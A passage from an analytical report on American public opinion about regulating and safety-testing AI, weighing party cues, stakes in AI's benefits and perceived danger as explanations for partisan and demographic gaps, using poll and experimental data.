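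Republicans may therefore support caution partly because they haven't heard a clear message from Trump. Only 40% of them approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% had no opinion. Two weeks later, he was promising never to "stifle" AI. Republican support for testing might fall if he repeated that often enough, even without a new argument about cost, and might rise if he endorsed a testing law.

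Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party is better at handling AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), however, found a partisan divide among local officials in surveys from 2022 and 2023. Republican officials consistently supported regulation less than Democrats did, although the gap showed signs of narrowing and a majority of the Republicans had come to support it.

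People can also take cues from which party is in power. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Americans' trust in the US to regulate AI effectively varied by party. Someone who distrusts the current administration may oppose tests run by its officials but support the same tests under the next president.

### Having more to lose

A second theory is that people who trust AI, or benefit from it, lose more when development slows. In Gallup's survey, 56% of people who chose speed trusted AI, compared with 30% of people who chose rules. This means that, among people who chose either one, those who trusted AI were more likely than the rest to choose speed.

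| | Chose rules | Chose speed | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who trusted AI | About 77% | About 16% | About 6% |
| All other adults | About 81% | About 6% | About 13% |

People who trusted AI were nearly three times as likely as everyone else to choose speed, but almost as likely to choose rules. Most of the difference in support for speed is because fewer of them were unsure. These figures show what each group chose, not whether people changed their answers, and trust in AI may be a result of people's views on regulation as well as a cause.

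Most heavy users of AI wanted more regulation, even though they have more to lose from a delay than non-users. In Annenberg's survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users, a gap within the margin of error.

Liking AI doesn't explain the party gap in Gallup's results very well either. An April 2026 Fox News poll found that 53% of Republicans had a favorable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavorable one. Independents viewed AI much as Democrats did, but on Gallup's question they chose rules exactly as often as Republicans did.

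The strongest evidence for the theory concerns people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, who probably gain more than most from new technology. In the seven-country experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 such people with 6,446 who had none of these advantages. A safety purpose raised a proposal's chance of winning by 8.5 percentage points less in the first group than in the second, give or take about 2 points. They hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, and it doesn't measure erosion of support.

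Well-educated people seem both to want regulation more than others do and to care somewhat more about its effect on innovation. Across the seven countries, support for regulating AI rose with education and income. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 80% of college graduates and 66% of other voters supported the bill requiring companies to test.

### Seeing more danger

The third theory is that people keep supporting safety rules when they think AI is dangerous, whatever their party. Lundgren and Tallberg predicted this before collecting their data, and they found that the preference for safety over innovation was stronger among people who saw AI as a risk to society, people who considered its consequences unpredictable, and people who expected it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology made little difference to this preference.

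That last result doesn't rule out the influence of party leaders in America. The researchers measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and an American can hold left-wing views on all three and still vote for Trump. The experiment also didn't attribute any of its proposals to a politician.

Greater concern about AI also doesn't predict greater support for testing in some groups. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI, yet 64% of women and 65% of men chose required review. This is largely because women were twice as likely to say they weren't sure. Among people who took a side, 79% of women and 71% of men chose required review. Engagious found that participants in its first round of focus groups supported its proposed safety measures whether or not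 they worried about catastrophic risks.

People can also fear something else more than a Chinese lead. In the Gingrich poll, 53% of Generation Z thought rapid AI development at home was the greater risk, compared with 31% of boomers and older voters. Generation Z also hardly moved after the warning. This fits the theory, but Generation Z's initial support for limits, which was the lowest of any group, does not.

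The conservatives in Engagious's groups worried more than the liberals about China getting advanced chips and using them against the United States. They accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. The men who feared that China wouldn't restrain itself did not turn against testing, as far as Engagious reports. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, which suggests that they objected less to safety rules than to the United States being the only country that followed them.
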